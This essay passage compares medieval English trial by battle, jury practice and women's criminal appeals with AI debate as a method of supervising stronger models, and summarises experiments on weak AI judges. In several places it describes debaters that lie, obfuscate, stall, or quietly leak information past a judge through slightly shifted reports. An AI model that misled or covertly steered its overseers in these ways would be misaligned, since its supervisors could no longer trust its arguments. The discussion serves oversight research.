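McKechnie believes that Henry II would gladly have abolished combat but chose to undermine it gradually. Henry let the two sides in a lawsuit agree to a jury, gave tenants the assize, limited who could bring a criminal appeal, and made the writ available to the accused. Two men could still fight if both were willing.

Sometimes a court used both a jury and combat in the same case. In 1220 William Smallwood, who admitted to killing a man and taking his horses, accused a long list of people of being his accomplices. One was so old that he could hardly move. The jurors knew nothing bad about him, and the court let him go. Two brothers, Adam and John, asked for a jury, but the sheriff and the knights of the county reported that both had a bad reputation. *Judicial Records (1220-83)* shows that the court then ordered combat because of this report, with Adam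 to fight first. Adam won, so William was hanged and both brothers went free under pledge despite their reputation.

In the later Middle Ages, according to Hall, most of the fighting was between approvers and the people they accused. Private appeals survived too, partly because of a timing problem. An accuser had a year and a day from the crime to bring an appeal. To avoid trying anyone twice, the Crown began to wait until this period was over before prosecuting, which gave criminals a year to escape. Parliament ended the delay in 1487, but it still allowed the wife or heir of a murdered man to bring an appeal after a jury had acquitted the accused. That is why William Ashford could still accuse Thornton in 1817.

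### Pressure on jurors

Although jurors did not have to fight, they had to go on living near the people they judged. In 1221 the jurors in a case about a killing at Ling named Robert Young as the killer. They later confessed that Roger Baryl, a local official, had urged them to do so, and swore that the real killer was Richard Goky. The court hanged Goky, apparently without doubting the jurors' second account.

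Juries could also be deliberately merciful. The punishment for felony was death, and Green (1985) finds in *Verdict According to Conscience* that medieval juries often adjusted the facts to save people from it, especially after sudden, unplanned killings and thefts without violence. The juries that answered the writ of life and limb acquitted far more often than they convicted. Some of those acquittals were probably correct, but jurors may have given others only because they thought hanging was too harsh.

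Powerful men caused more trouble. Seipp (2016) describes in *Magna Carta in the Late Middle Ages* how fourteenth- and fifteenth-century lords bribed or threatened jurors, or the sheriffs who chose them, to win cases for their tenants and friends. Sometimes a lord only had to come into court and stand next to one of the parties. The legal name for this interference was maintenance. Parliament passed statute after statute against it between 1275 and 1429, which suggests they did not work very well.

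Lawyers found ways around local juries. In 1413 Chief Justice Thirning said that there was so much maintenance in the countryside that people had to be able to contest land through writs of trespass. These let a claimant pretend that the wrong had happened in another county, where jurors had less reason to be afraid. In 1441 another chief justice, Newton, said that a man whose goods had been taken in Middlesex by someone powerful could sue in York if he doubted that a Middlesex jury would find the truth. Jurors from another county were safer but less likely to know what had happened, a problem that *Glanvill*'s rule on knights had tried to prevent.

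Others avoided juries. Some petitioned the Chancellor, who could summon a powerful defendant and fine him if he disobeyed, and some agreed to arbitration. A few prominent men acting as arbitrators were harder to frighten than a jury of twelve neighbours, but they tended to split the difference, so a man with a perfect claim might get only half of it. Seipp finds that about one in 400 fourteenth-century law reports mentions arbitration, compared with one in 30 from the fifteenth century.

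At the end of the fifteenth century, the king's council also began sitting as the Star Chamber, a court without a jury, to discipline nobles whom the ordinary courts could not control. Later kings used it against their opponents, and Parliament abolished it in 1641. One complaint was that it denied people trial by jury.

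## How the right to refuse changed who accused

After a killing, the dead man's family could usually choose who would accuse the killer. The accused could challenge the dead man's brother to combat if the brother brought the accusation, but could not challenge the widow if she brought it. In thirteenth-century England, women brought most private accusations of homicide.

### The records

Klerman collected more than 1,200 appeals of felony heard by the king's travelling justices between 1194 and 1294. They come from parts of fourteen counties, chosen because more of their records survive. The sample is not random, but which records survived depended largely on accidents such as damp and rats, which are unlikely to have destroyed more of one sex's cases than the other's.

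Women brought 36% of the appeals, a high share compared with the few other places where historians have counted. Women were 6% of prosecutors in Staffordshire between 1740 and 1800, and about 10% in Florence in the mid-fourteenth century, although the procedures there were different. The women who brought appeals were not mainly of high rank. Klerman could trace the status of nine who did so in Huntingdonshire in 1286, and seven were villagers.

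The women's share varied greatly by crime, and so did the results:

| Crime | Appeals brought by women | Guilty verdicts: male accuser | Guilty verdicts: female accuser | Settled: male accuser | Settled: female accuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11% | 62% | 61% | 35% | 45% |
| Homicide | 65% | 29% | 33% | 4% | 7% |
| Theft | 20% | 39% | 38% | 29% | 33% |
| Rape | 100% | – | 38% | – | 56% |
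| Other or unknown | 14% | 53% | 73% | 35% | 36% |
| All | 36% | 55% | 40% | 29% | 27% |

For assault, homicide and theft, juries convicted about as often when the accuser was a woman as when the accuser was a man. Men's accusations led to conviction more often overall (bottom row) because most were of assault, for which juries convicted readily, while nearly half of the women's were of homicide, for which they did not. The overall gap therefore doesn't show that juries trusted women less. None of the differences within a crime is statistically significant, and some of the numbers are small, with only 34 of the men's homicide accusations ending in a verdict.

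The settlement figures are misleading in the same way. Women settled slightly less often than men overall, but more often for every crime that both sexes prosecuted. The reason is hard to know because the records seldom give the terms. Women may have been under more pressure to accept a poor offer, or they may have bargained better because the accused could not threaten them with battle.

### Why the widow and not the brother

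Klerman thinks that families probably preferred female accusers because women could not be made to fight. A family that had already lost one member to a killer had good reason not to risk another. Men may have feared battle even though it was rare. The historian C. A. F. Meekings found that courts scheduled a battle in only fifteen of well over a thousand appeals between 1234 and 1249, and that none of the fifteen took place. But when an accused man did demand battle, the accuser nearly always withdrew or settled, and other men may have been too frightened to accuse anyone.

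Klerman considers several other causes. The law usually expected the victim to prosecute, which explains why women brought all the rape cases. The procedure may also have made those cases less distressing for the woman than in later centuries, because nobody cross-examined her in court. Wives sometimes acted for husbands who were away at war or busy with the harvest, which may account for some of the appeals over a husband's injuries or stolen goods.

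None of this explains who brought the homicide accusations, and neither does the rule that an accuser had to have seen the crime. The courts rarely enforced that rule, and women are unlikely to have witnessed twice as many killings as their male relatives did.

Custom is a more serious rival explanation. Widows accusing their husbands' killers brought 51% of homicide appeals, perhaps simply because people expected them to. Klerman suggests that this custom may have arisen because widows did not have to fight, which is plausible but hard to test.

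His figures give some reason to think that custom mattered in its own right. Mothers, sisters and other female relatives brought only 14% of the homicide appeals, while men brought 35%, so when the accuser was not the widow, it was a man about seven times in ten. Families that cared only about avoiding combat would have sent a mother or sister more often, although some may have been put off because the law did not allow these women to accuse. The exemption probably made widows more attractive as accusers, but it can't be the only reason families chose them.

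It is also unclear how much choice the women had. Meekings saw them as pawns of their male relatives. Klerman accepts that families may have pressured them, but thinks being able to prosecute still gave them some power. An accuser had to speak in court herself, and if the accused stayed away, the county court would outlaw him only after she had appeared five times. About a quarter of the women's appeals ended in outlawry.

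The lecture *In defence of their families* examines inquests into accusations that the accused called malicious. In it, Butler describes women who used appeals to pursue feuds, bargain over dowries and blackmail people. The inquest records are bound to contain many dubious accusations, so they can't show how common such behaviour was. But they show that some women used appeals for their own ends or their family's, whether or not the accused was guilty.

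### Chapter 54 of Magna Carta

A woman who accused a man of homicide put his life at risk, while she usually risked no more than a fine. Because she was excused from battle, a man who fought well also lost the chance to win by force. An exemption like this is likely to attract people who want to accuse someone without sharing the danger. An AI developer with a choice of judges might likewise send a dispute to one that could decline it, if the fallback was more likely to give the answer the developer wanted.

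English law did not make women fight, but it limited what they could prosecute. Chapter 54 of Magna Carta forbade arresting or imprisoning a man because a woman had accused him of homicide, unless the victim was "her own husband" (Magna Carta Project translation). A mother could no longer have her son's killer locked up by accusing him.

McKechnie points out that this limit was hardly new. Under the rule in *Glanvill*, a woman could already accuse someone of homicide only over her husband's death, on the grounds that husband and wife "are one flesh". The limit therefore predates Klerman's cases and can't have been a reaction to them, though women may have been just as prominent as accusers before his records begin.

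McKechnie thinks the barons wanted to remove an unfair advantage. In his account, a woman could appoint a champion to fight for her, while the man she accused had to fight in person. Klerman says he is mistaken, because women could not hire champions in criminal appeals. Even on McKechnie's own evidence, the advantage would have been small, since men accused by women in 1201 and 1203 went to the ordeal instead of fighting.

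Most historians who have written about the limit give a better version of this argument, in which the unfairness was that the accused could not fight at all. Fear of battle discouraged men, but not women, from making false accusations. A manuscript report of a case from 1297 gives this reason, that a man accused by a woman does not have "the same advantage of defending by his body". But it dates from eighty years after Magna Carta, and it also says that women are changeable, which has nothing to do with combat.

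The argument has other weaknesses. A widow was no more able to fight than a mother or sister, yet she kept her right to accuse. And chapter 54 did not restrict maimed men or men over sixty, even though they could also refuse battle.

The courts had sometimes dealt differently with accusers who were maimed or too old to fight. The notes to *Angevin Reform of the Appeal of Felony* describe three such cases at Lincoln in 1202. In each, the court ordered the ordeal of hot iron and let the accused decide whether he or his accuser would carry it. All three chose the accuser, who then withdrew or settled. These accusers were excused from combat but faced the ordeal instead, so their exemption was worth much less than a woman's.

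The conviction rates offer little support for the idea that women made more false accusations than men. If they had, juries should have acquitted more of the people women accused, unless the weakest cases never reached a jury. Many cases never did. At Lincoln in 1202, only three of 86 women's appeals went to trial.

Other explanations do not involve battle. Helmholz (1999), in *Magna Carta and the ius commune*, compares more than half of the charter's chapters with the Roman and Church law of the time and finds many similarities. Klerman reports that Helmholz thinks the limit on women was copied from those systems. Queen's University's *Magna Carta and women's rights* (2015) takes chapter 54 as proof that courts valued a woman's testimony less than a man's. This fits the attitudes of the period, but it doesn't explain why a woman's word was good enough when the victim was her husband. Klerman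 concludes that nobody has satisfactorily explained the limit. Protecting men from accusers they could not challenge is a likely motive, but it has not been established.

Klerman also disagrees with the usual view that chapter 54 merely repeated the old rule. The rule gave the accused a defence at trial, but it did not settle whether the sheriff should arrest him before then. Chapter 54 forbade the arrest. This would explain why the chapter mentions only homicide, the one crime for which sheriffs routinely jailed people before trial.

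Two later cases show officials applying the charter. In Bedfordshire in 1275, a woman was about to have a man outlawed for killing her brother when the sheriff received a royal order to observe the charter, and the county court did not outlaw him. In 1286, the justices fined the county of Huntingdonshire for admitting a mother's appeal over her son's death.

### How judges got around the limit

Despite these cases, the limit did not stop women from making forbidden accusations. Klerman finds that at least 22% of women's appeals broke the rules. The sources disagree on whether a woman was allowed to prosecute someone for assaulting her. If she was not, the figure is 31%.

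Judges usually ignored the problem unless the accused complained. Few of the accused had lawyers, so many did not know they could complain, and judges did not tell them. *Bracton* says it is not the court's job to show a man "how he ought to make his defence".

A Wiltshire case from 1249 shows how much a woman could gain from this. Alice, the widow of Henry of Wyly, was living in a Salisbury house that had belonged to him. Henry's sister claimed that the couple had never married, and the city court gave her the house. Alice then accused the mayor and two other men of throwing her out by force. She had no right to bring this appeal, because it concerned neither rape nor the killing of her husband. The mayor was dead by the time of the trial, but the other two did not object and said they had only been carrying out the city court's judgment. The royal justices found that the city court had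 no authority to hear the case and ordered both men into custody. Alice proved that she had been married and got her house back.

If the accused did object, judges nearly always declared the appeal void, and early in the century this normally set him free. *Angevin Reform of the Appeal of Felony* finds only three cases from the reigns of Richard I and John in which justices threw out an appeal and then took any interest in whether the charge was true.

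This changed soon after juries replaced the ordeal. From the 1220s, judges who had thrown out a woman's appeal still asked the jury about the charge, so the accused had to stand trial even though he had won his legal argument. Officially, the king was now the prosecutor, and the purpose was to preserve his peace.

In Shropshire in 1256, for instance, a widow named Agnes accused eight men of trying to break into her house at Tedstill in the middle of the night. Four of them did not come to court, and a fifth was a cleric, whom the Church claimed the right to try. The remaining three objected that a woman could bring an appeal in only two situations. The court agreed and voided her appeal, then asked the jury what had happened. The jurors said that the men had broken in to take possession of the house, not to rob her. The justices ordered the men to jail because they had broken in unlawfully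 and at night, and the three who had objected paid forty shillings to avoid jail.

Klerman thinks judges cared more about punishing the guilty than about technical rules. The limit on women's accusations was meant to keep some cases out of court, but a jury was already present, so the judges could easily try them. They could not have done this if the only alternative to a woman's appeal had been to release the accused.

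Prosecution in the king's name also helped men who were afraid to fight. From 1218, juries played a large part in cases that accusers had abandoned. A man could accuse his brother's killer, then drop the case to avoid battle and pay a fine, and by the late thirteenth century the killer would almost certainly face a jury anyway. A woman could still pursue her case to the end without risking battle or a fine for dropping it. She also did not have to worry that the court might let the accused go without a trial, as it occasionally did after a man withdrew. Some people also believed that a man convicted in the king's name could not be hanged, though *Bracton* seems to contradict this.

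Women eventually lost most of their role in prosecuting homicide for a different reason. Accusations by local juries gradually replaced private appeals, and women could not sit on those juries. Klerman estimates that women brought about 20% of all homicide prosecutions, including both appeals and jury accusations, at the start of the thirteenth century and less than 7% by the end.

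## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

English law excused fighters, but AI debaters are often two copies of the same model, so neither needs excusing. The weak party is the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the supervisor as "the weakest participant". Applied literally, the English rule would let a small model refuse to debate a large one, but it would not address whether a small model should have to judge two large ones.

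The comparison with the English courts may still be useful if the AI judge resembles an unfit fighter after all, or the justices who presided over the combat, or a juror who did not know the facts.

### The judge as fighter, court or juror

A weak AI judge is like an unfit fighter if the debaters are fighting against the judge's understanding. A lying debater is doing this, since it wins only if the judge fails to see through the lie. Some medieval litigants even fought their judges. Lea's *Superstition and Force*, a nineteenth-century history of trial procedures, covers the practice of challenging judges as well as witnesses.

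But the honest debater is trying to help the judge, and loses its audience if the judge withdraws. The judge also has no case of its own to pursue after declining, unlike an accuser of sixty who refused combat but still wanted to win and hoped a jury would agree with him. Treating the judge as a fighter would also mean excusing it by a category such as size, and such categories would have the same gaps that left William Ashford without an exemption.

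The justices at a combat needed neither strength nor knowledge of the dispute, because they only had to see who won. A proclamation that Leeson quotes forbade spectators to speak or make any sign that might help either man. The justices' job was similar to that of a novice who counts the score at the end of a game of Go. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. Debate still works in theory with such a judge, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

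A weak judge would rarely need to decline if every debate ended in something as easy to judge as a Go score. The dispute about the median program ends that way, because anyone can compare 3 with 2.5, but a dispute about whether a research plan is promising probably wouldn't.

The comparison with the justices also fails because an AI judge that declines keeps its hardest cases out of the contest. In Leeson's account, the justices sent their hardest cases to it, ordering combat over land when they could not tell from the evidence who owned it. They could use combat for cases they did not understand because watching a fight did not require that understanding, but an AI judge has to understand at least the step that decides the debate.

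The juror is the closest match to an AI judge, because both decide between other people and can do harm by guessing. *Glanvill*'s rule on knights who did not know the truth suggests that an AI judge should lose nothing by admitting ignorance, and that the case should go to someone who knows more. But the rule relied on the knight's word, and he knew whether he had seen the land change hands. A model that has misread a proof may still be confident that it understood the proof.

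### Fairness to the person and accuracy of the result

A court might excuse a man of seventy from combat for fairness, because it is cruel to make him risk his life, or for accuracy, because his defeat would not show whether his accusation was true. The English exemptions fit fairness better. A peer's dignity, one ground for exemption, did not affect how reliable a fight was. And anyone who fully believed that God chose the winner had no reason to excuse anybody for the sake of accuracy, since God could make a man of seventy win.

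People still argue over whether trials exist to treat the parties fairly or to find the truth. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, defends the American system as a set of rights that protect individual dignity, including the rights to a lawyer and to confront witnesses. In this adversarial system, each side presents its own case to a fairly passive judge or jury. The American judge Jerome Frank attacked adversarial trials in a chapter called "The Fight Theory vs the Truth Theory", which is the subject of Bankowski's *The value of truth* (1981). The two positions are partly compatible, because a defendant can be entitled to question a witness even if the answers only confuse the jury.

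Fairness gives little reason to excuse an AI judge, which has no life, liberty or land at stake. A human judge has slightly more to fear. Irving and colleagues worry that a strong enough model could talk a person into doing something dangerous, and they suggest keeping each statement short to make this harder.

A debater could also influence a judge more subtly, without lying or causing a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical model in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any of them. Each report only has to be roughly right, so the first debater can shift them all slightly and still win. Together, the shifted reports can reveal information about a question that nobody asked, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a debater might win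 an argument about whether a drug works by choosing true facts that also make its manufacturer look good. Letting the judge decline would not prevent this, because the judge may have fully understood the debate.

So the case for declining has to rest on accuracy. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates. It can follow 60 of them and gets 90% of those right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets half right, for a total of 74 correct verdicts. If it declines those 40 and the fallback gets 70% of them right, the total rises to 82. If the fallback is a persuasive model that misleads people and gets only 40% right, the total falls to 70. The judge also has to know which 40 debates to decline.

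Accuracy matters most to the people who rely on the verdict. Someone about to run a disputed program on hospital records is better off knowing that nobody could check it than believing that a judge approved it. In trial by battle, a man of sixty could still choose to fight, because the exemption was for his benefit. An AI judge's power to decline protects the people who rely on its verdict, so the judge should not be free to waive it. It should have to decline if it can't follow a debate and a better fallback exists.

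### Did combat favour the side in the right?

Trial by battle is a poor model for a method that is supposed to find the truth if the better fighter was no more likely to be telling it. The official view was that God favoured the rightful side. Lea treats combat as an older custom that Christians turned into an appeal to God. The Church itself came to reject ordeals, a similar kind of proof, and *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 Against Ordeals* (Baldwin, 1961) traces the thinking behind the Fourth Lateran Council's decision against them.

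Belief in divine judgment could have made a trial informative even if God did not intervene, as Leeson has argued about ordeals. If guilty people expected God to expose them, they would confess, settle or flee, and only innocent people would agree to put a hand in boiling water. The priests could then make sure the water was not too hot.

*Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010), a medieval historian's reply, points out that some people took the ordeal and failed it. One was Sentemir. In 988 a monastery near Barcelona accused him of having his wife burn his brother's will, which had left the monks a generous bequest. He volunteered for the boiling water because he thought he knew spells that would protect him. The water burned his hand, and he confessed. The theory also requires everyone to believe in the ordeal except the priests who were rigging it.

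These objections concern ordeals, but some apply to combat too. The fighters' oath about amulets suggests that some people thought magic could help a fighter win. In land cases, a man with a guilty conscience could also send a champion to fight for him.

Some disputes were about facts that a fight could hardly reveal. *Trial by Battle in France and England* (Elema, 2012) describes a 1455 case in Valenciennes, where Jacotin Plouvier accused a tailor, Mahiot Coquel, of murdering his kinsman in an ambush. Coquel admitted the killing but said it was self-defence. The town's provost told Plouvier to withdraw the accusation or prove it in combat, and he chose combat. Elema thinks that trials by battle, whether fought or only threatened, were mainly about the participants' reputations. A fight could settle which of the two men deserved respect without settling who had attacked whom.

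### Leeson's violent auctions

Leeson's theory explains land battles without assuming that God decided them or that they revealed the truth. It covers 1066 to 1179, when land was hard to sell because the holder usually needed the consent of his lord and his heirs. If a court gave land to someone who had little use for it, he could not easily sell it to someone who had more use for it. Leeson argues that when judges could not identify the rightful owner, the next best thing was to give the land to whichever party valued it more. Combat did this by making both sides bid for champions.

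Leeson models the fight as an all-pay auction, in which both sides pay their bids and only one gets the prize. If the demandant spends d on champions and the tenant spends t, the demandant wins with probability d/(d + t). Suppose the land is worth £30 to the demandant and £20 to the tenant. The demandant then does best by spending £7.20 and the tenant by spending £4.80, which gives the demandant a 60% chance of winning. In an ordinary auction the demandant would be certain to win, but he would have to pay slightly more than £20. The fight costs the two sides only £12 in total. Leeson counts this as an advantage because whoever receives the money has a reason to encourage false claims, and a champion who could earn £20 from a lawsuit would have more reason to stir one up than a champion who could earn £7.

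These formulas don't include rightful ownership, so the demandant in this example would beat the true owner 60% of the time even if his claim were fraudulent. Leeson accepts this, since he thinks the courts used combat only when they couldn't tell who the owner was. But even if the aim was to find the person who valued the land more, combat with 60% accuracy was not much better than tossing a coin, which would have cost nothing.

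Spending on champions also depended on wealth. An abbot of Meaux hired seven champions for a dispute over fishing rights, apparently so that his opponent, another abbot, would be left with a worse one. Leeson replies that a poorer party might have borrowed money or got help from his lord, and that the courts seem to have barred combat between people of very different status. He has no data on how much people spent on champions, so it is hard to know how much these things helped poorer parties.

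Most of Leeson's evidence comes from after 1179. His examples of famous and expensive champions are from the thirteenth century, and he cites in a footnote the historian M. J. Russell's view that champions were more likely to be genuine witnesses in earlier periods. If so, a demandant in 1120 could not simply hire the best fighter he could afford, and the auction would have worked badly in the period the theory is supposed to explain. The theory also depends on a general picture of feudal landholding. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* describes how historians have attacked that picture, notably Susan Reynolds in a 1994 book.

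Leeson's model predicts that most parties would settle once they knew who the champions were. Russell found 598 English cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle, and champions or parties fought in only 123 of them. At least 82 of those fights were in criminal cases, which Leeson's theory doesn't cover, and he concedes that some of the cases without a fight may have ended because somebody died or failed to appear. People would also settle if they feared losing or had demanded combat as a bluff.

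A twelfth-century case shows how little the terms of a settlement could depend on who was right. The champions of a prior and a knight called Edward fought until they were both exhausted and sat down. The parties then agreed that Edward would keep the land and pay the prior 19 shillings a year. Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight, and Leeson remarks that the prior could have got a better deal if he had known.

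### Why honesty might help a debater

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, debate gives the honest side an advantage that combat did not. Owning a wood didn't make someone a better fighter than a fraud who claimed it, but an honest debater can use facts that a liar has to explain away. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says that the animal is a dog and the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so Bob needs another lie. If he runs out of plausible ones, she can settle the argument by revealing a single pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely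 difficult to lie.

The pixel matters because neither player can fake it. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Trial by battle always had this problem, since the fight never revealed the disputed fact.

The judge also has to recognise a good reply. In the original version of debate, a debater caught lying automatically loses. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped this rule from its experiments, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

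Sometimes even an honest debater cannot answer an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument so large or tangled that neither the honest debater nor the judge can find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the honest debater can then only guess where the mistake is. If the judge treats the failure to answer as proof that the honest debater is wrong, debate becomes more like trial by battle, in which a man who could not defend himself lost whether or not he was right.

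A debater may also try to avoid losing without making a good argument. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) found that debaters in a simple mathematical model had reasons to confuse the judge or to stall. The tenant's champion in a land battle had a similar reason to stall, because he could win by holding out until the stars appeared.

The comparison with combat is least accurate when the judge can follow the argument, because honesty then helps a debater in a way it never helped a fighter. The comparison becomes more accurate as the judge gets weaker.

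### What a rule on declining has to settle

A rule for AI judges would have to answer five questions.

- Who may decline? A developer could excuse whole categories of judge, as English law mostly did with accusers, or let any judge decline any debate that it can't follow. The developer also has to decide whether declining is optional.
- Who checks? A judge's confusion is harder to see than a missing hand, so the developer has to take its word for it or test it on debates with known answers.
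- When must the judge decide? An early deadline, like the one for medieval accusers, would stop a judge from backing out because it disliked where the argument was going, but it might pass before the judge knew that the debate was too hard.
- Who bears the cost? Men accused of felony once had to pay the king for an inquest that might save them from combat. If a larger model takes over from a weak judge, the developer pays for it. If nobody takes over and neither debater earns a reward, the honest debater has made the better case for nothing.
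- What happens to the case? An excused accuser got a jury, while William Ashford got nothing. The answer also affects the debate itself, because a debater that expects to lose may try to make the judge decline if it thinks the fallback will treat it better.

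## When a judge is too weak for debate to help

English law excused accusers from trial by battle at sixty. To excuse AI judges from debates in the same way, a developer would need to know the level of ability below which debate does not help. Irving and colleagues expected such a level to exist but did not know where it was. Later experiments have found that some judges gain nothing from debate and others do worse after hearing one, but these are not always the weakest judges.

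### Looking for a minimum

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debate each other in front of four different judges, using nine sets of 128 questions. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths and logic problems, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was more accurate when it answered alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did about as well either way. Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate when it judged copies of itself than when it answered alone. Debate seemed to need a judge that was weaker than the debaters, but not as weak as Gemma 7B, which probably couldn't learn much from the arguments. Another possible explanation is that poor judges lack practice rather than ability, since developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

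In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) assume that skill at any game, including judging debates, depends on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level of ability, more ability makes no difference, just as one toddler is no better than another at chess. Skill then rises in a straight line with ability up to a second level, beyond which the player cannot do any better. The first level would be the minimum strength for a judge.

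They gave each of thirteen models one rating as a judge and another as a debater, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' rating is D, the chance that the judge picks the right side is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right half the time. A judge rated 200 points higher is right 76% of the time, and one rated 200 points lower is right 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

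Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, J rose with general ability and D did not. A more capable model presumably argues better for both the wrong answer and the right one. If so, the judge's own ability matters more than how far ahead the debaters are. The evidence is thin, because each of the four question sets had only 20 questions, and on one of them J hardly rose either. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far stronger.

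Engels and colleagues then used the curves to estimate how well supervision works across large gaps. They imagine a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises one stronger still, and every link has to succeed. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven, the best chain of debates succeeds 51.7% of the time. The three other games, such as catching a flaw that a model has hidden in a program, succeed only 9% to 14% of the time. But a judge could get 50% of debates right by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate is therefore barely better than guessing at this gap, and its success rate falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

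### When the critic is better than the judge

Elasky tested whether a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A large model wrote and defended the answer, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A smaller model judged whether the answer was right. Under consultancy, the judge heard only the defence, and the consultant always defended its own answer. Kenton and colleagues had instead made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time in their main comparison in 2024, which made consultancy easier to beat.

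The code tasks were 976 problems from programming contests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Elasky scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43. In the table, a gain of 14 points over consultancy means a macro-F1 0.14 higher than under consultancy. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

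| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

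The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. The capability gap does not explain which judges gained, because it was almost the same in the first pairing (8.5 points) as in the gpt-oss pairing (8.7 points), but debate helped the first judge ten times as much. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself and still gained 14 points from debate.

In all three successful pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Elasky measured this by comparing the critic's opinions with the verdicts the judge gave after seeing only the proposed answer. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. In the successful ones, the judge's score after hearing the critic came within three points of the critic's own.

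The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' decisions and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a test case. The three judges that gained from debate did such work in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. The gpt-oss-20B judge did it in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, and Qwen3-4B dropped from 67% to 53%. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of testing them. No person has checked Claude's labels, though a consistent bias would affect both formats.

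In one of the successful debates, the problem was to build a tree, a branching network of n points, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program when they worked. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a tree with three points, whose total must be at least 5. The program accepted a total of 3, so the judge rejected the program.

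The gpt-oss-20B judge missed a similar opportunity. A program printed 4 for input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic named this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for 0, although no such rule existed. It declared the program correct with a stated confidence of 99%.

Weak judges can also change their verdicts often without becoming more accurate. When Elasky added further speeches after the critic's first statement, Qwen3-4B changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting an answer to accepting it, but its error rate hardly changed. Its score fell by 5.6 points when it was given two consultants defending different answers instead of one consultant. The judges in the successful pairings changed few verdicts after the critic's first statement, so a single critique gave them nearly all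 the benefit of a debate with less computation.

Debate helped mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers. The three successful judges wrongly accepted an answer in 16% to 28% of cases under consultancy and 8% to 19% under debate. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training, because it rewards that answer.

### Testing a judge before using it

Elasky proposes that developers run an audit before relying on debate. The developer collects a small sample of tasks with known answers, similar to those the judge will face. The judge, working alone, assesses a proposed answer to each task, and the critic assesses the same answers. If the critic is no better than the judge, the developer should not use debate for these tasks. If the critic is better, the developer still has to find out whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky also thinks judges should be free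 to conclude that neither side has supported its position, which comes close to letting them decline the debate.

This audit compares the judge with the critic it will hear, whereas English courts never compared an accuser with the man he would have to fight. But the audit needs tasks with known answers, and long research plans don't have them. A developer could run it on easier tasks and approve a judge that fails on the harder ones.

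Debate helps a judge less as the judge gets stronger. Elasky gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was as large as the debaters. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge scored much higher than the old one under consultancy (0.805 against 0.692) but only slightly higher under debate (0.837 against 0.833). The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one, so adding a critic may be an alternative to using a stronger judge.

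Part of the original gain came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. These instructions encouraged the smaller judge to invent faults. In one debate, both debaters rightly said that a program was correct, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that a line of the program already prevented. With simpler instructions, this judge's consultancy score rose to 0.774 and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it began to produce more verdicts that the software could not read. A developer would have to repeat the audit after changing the instructions or either model.

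Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so we can't tell whether either problem alone would have caused the failure. The successful pairings involved the most capable models, so some other effect of capability might explain the results. Elasky's experiments could have missed a gain of three to five points in the failed pairings.

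### Training debaters against a fixed judge

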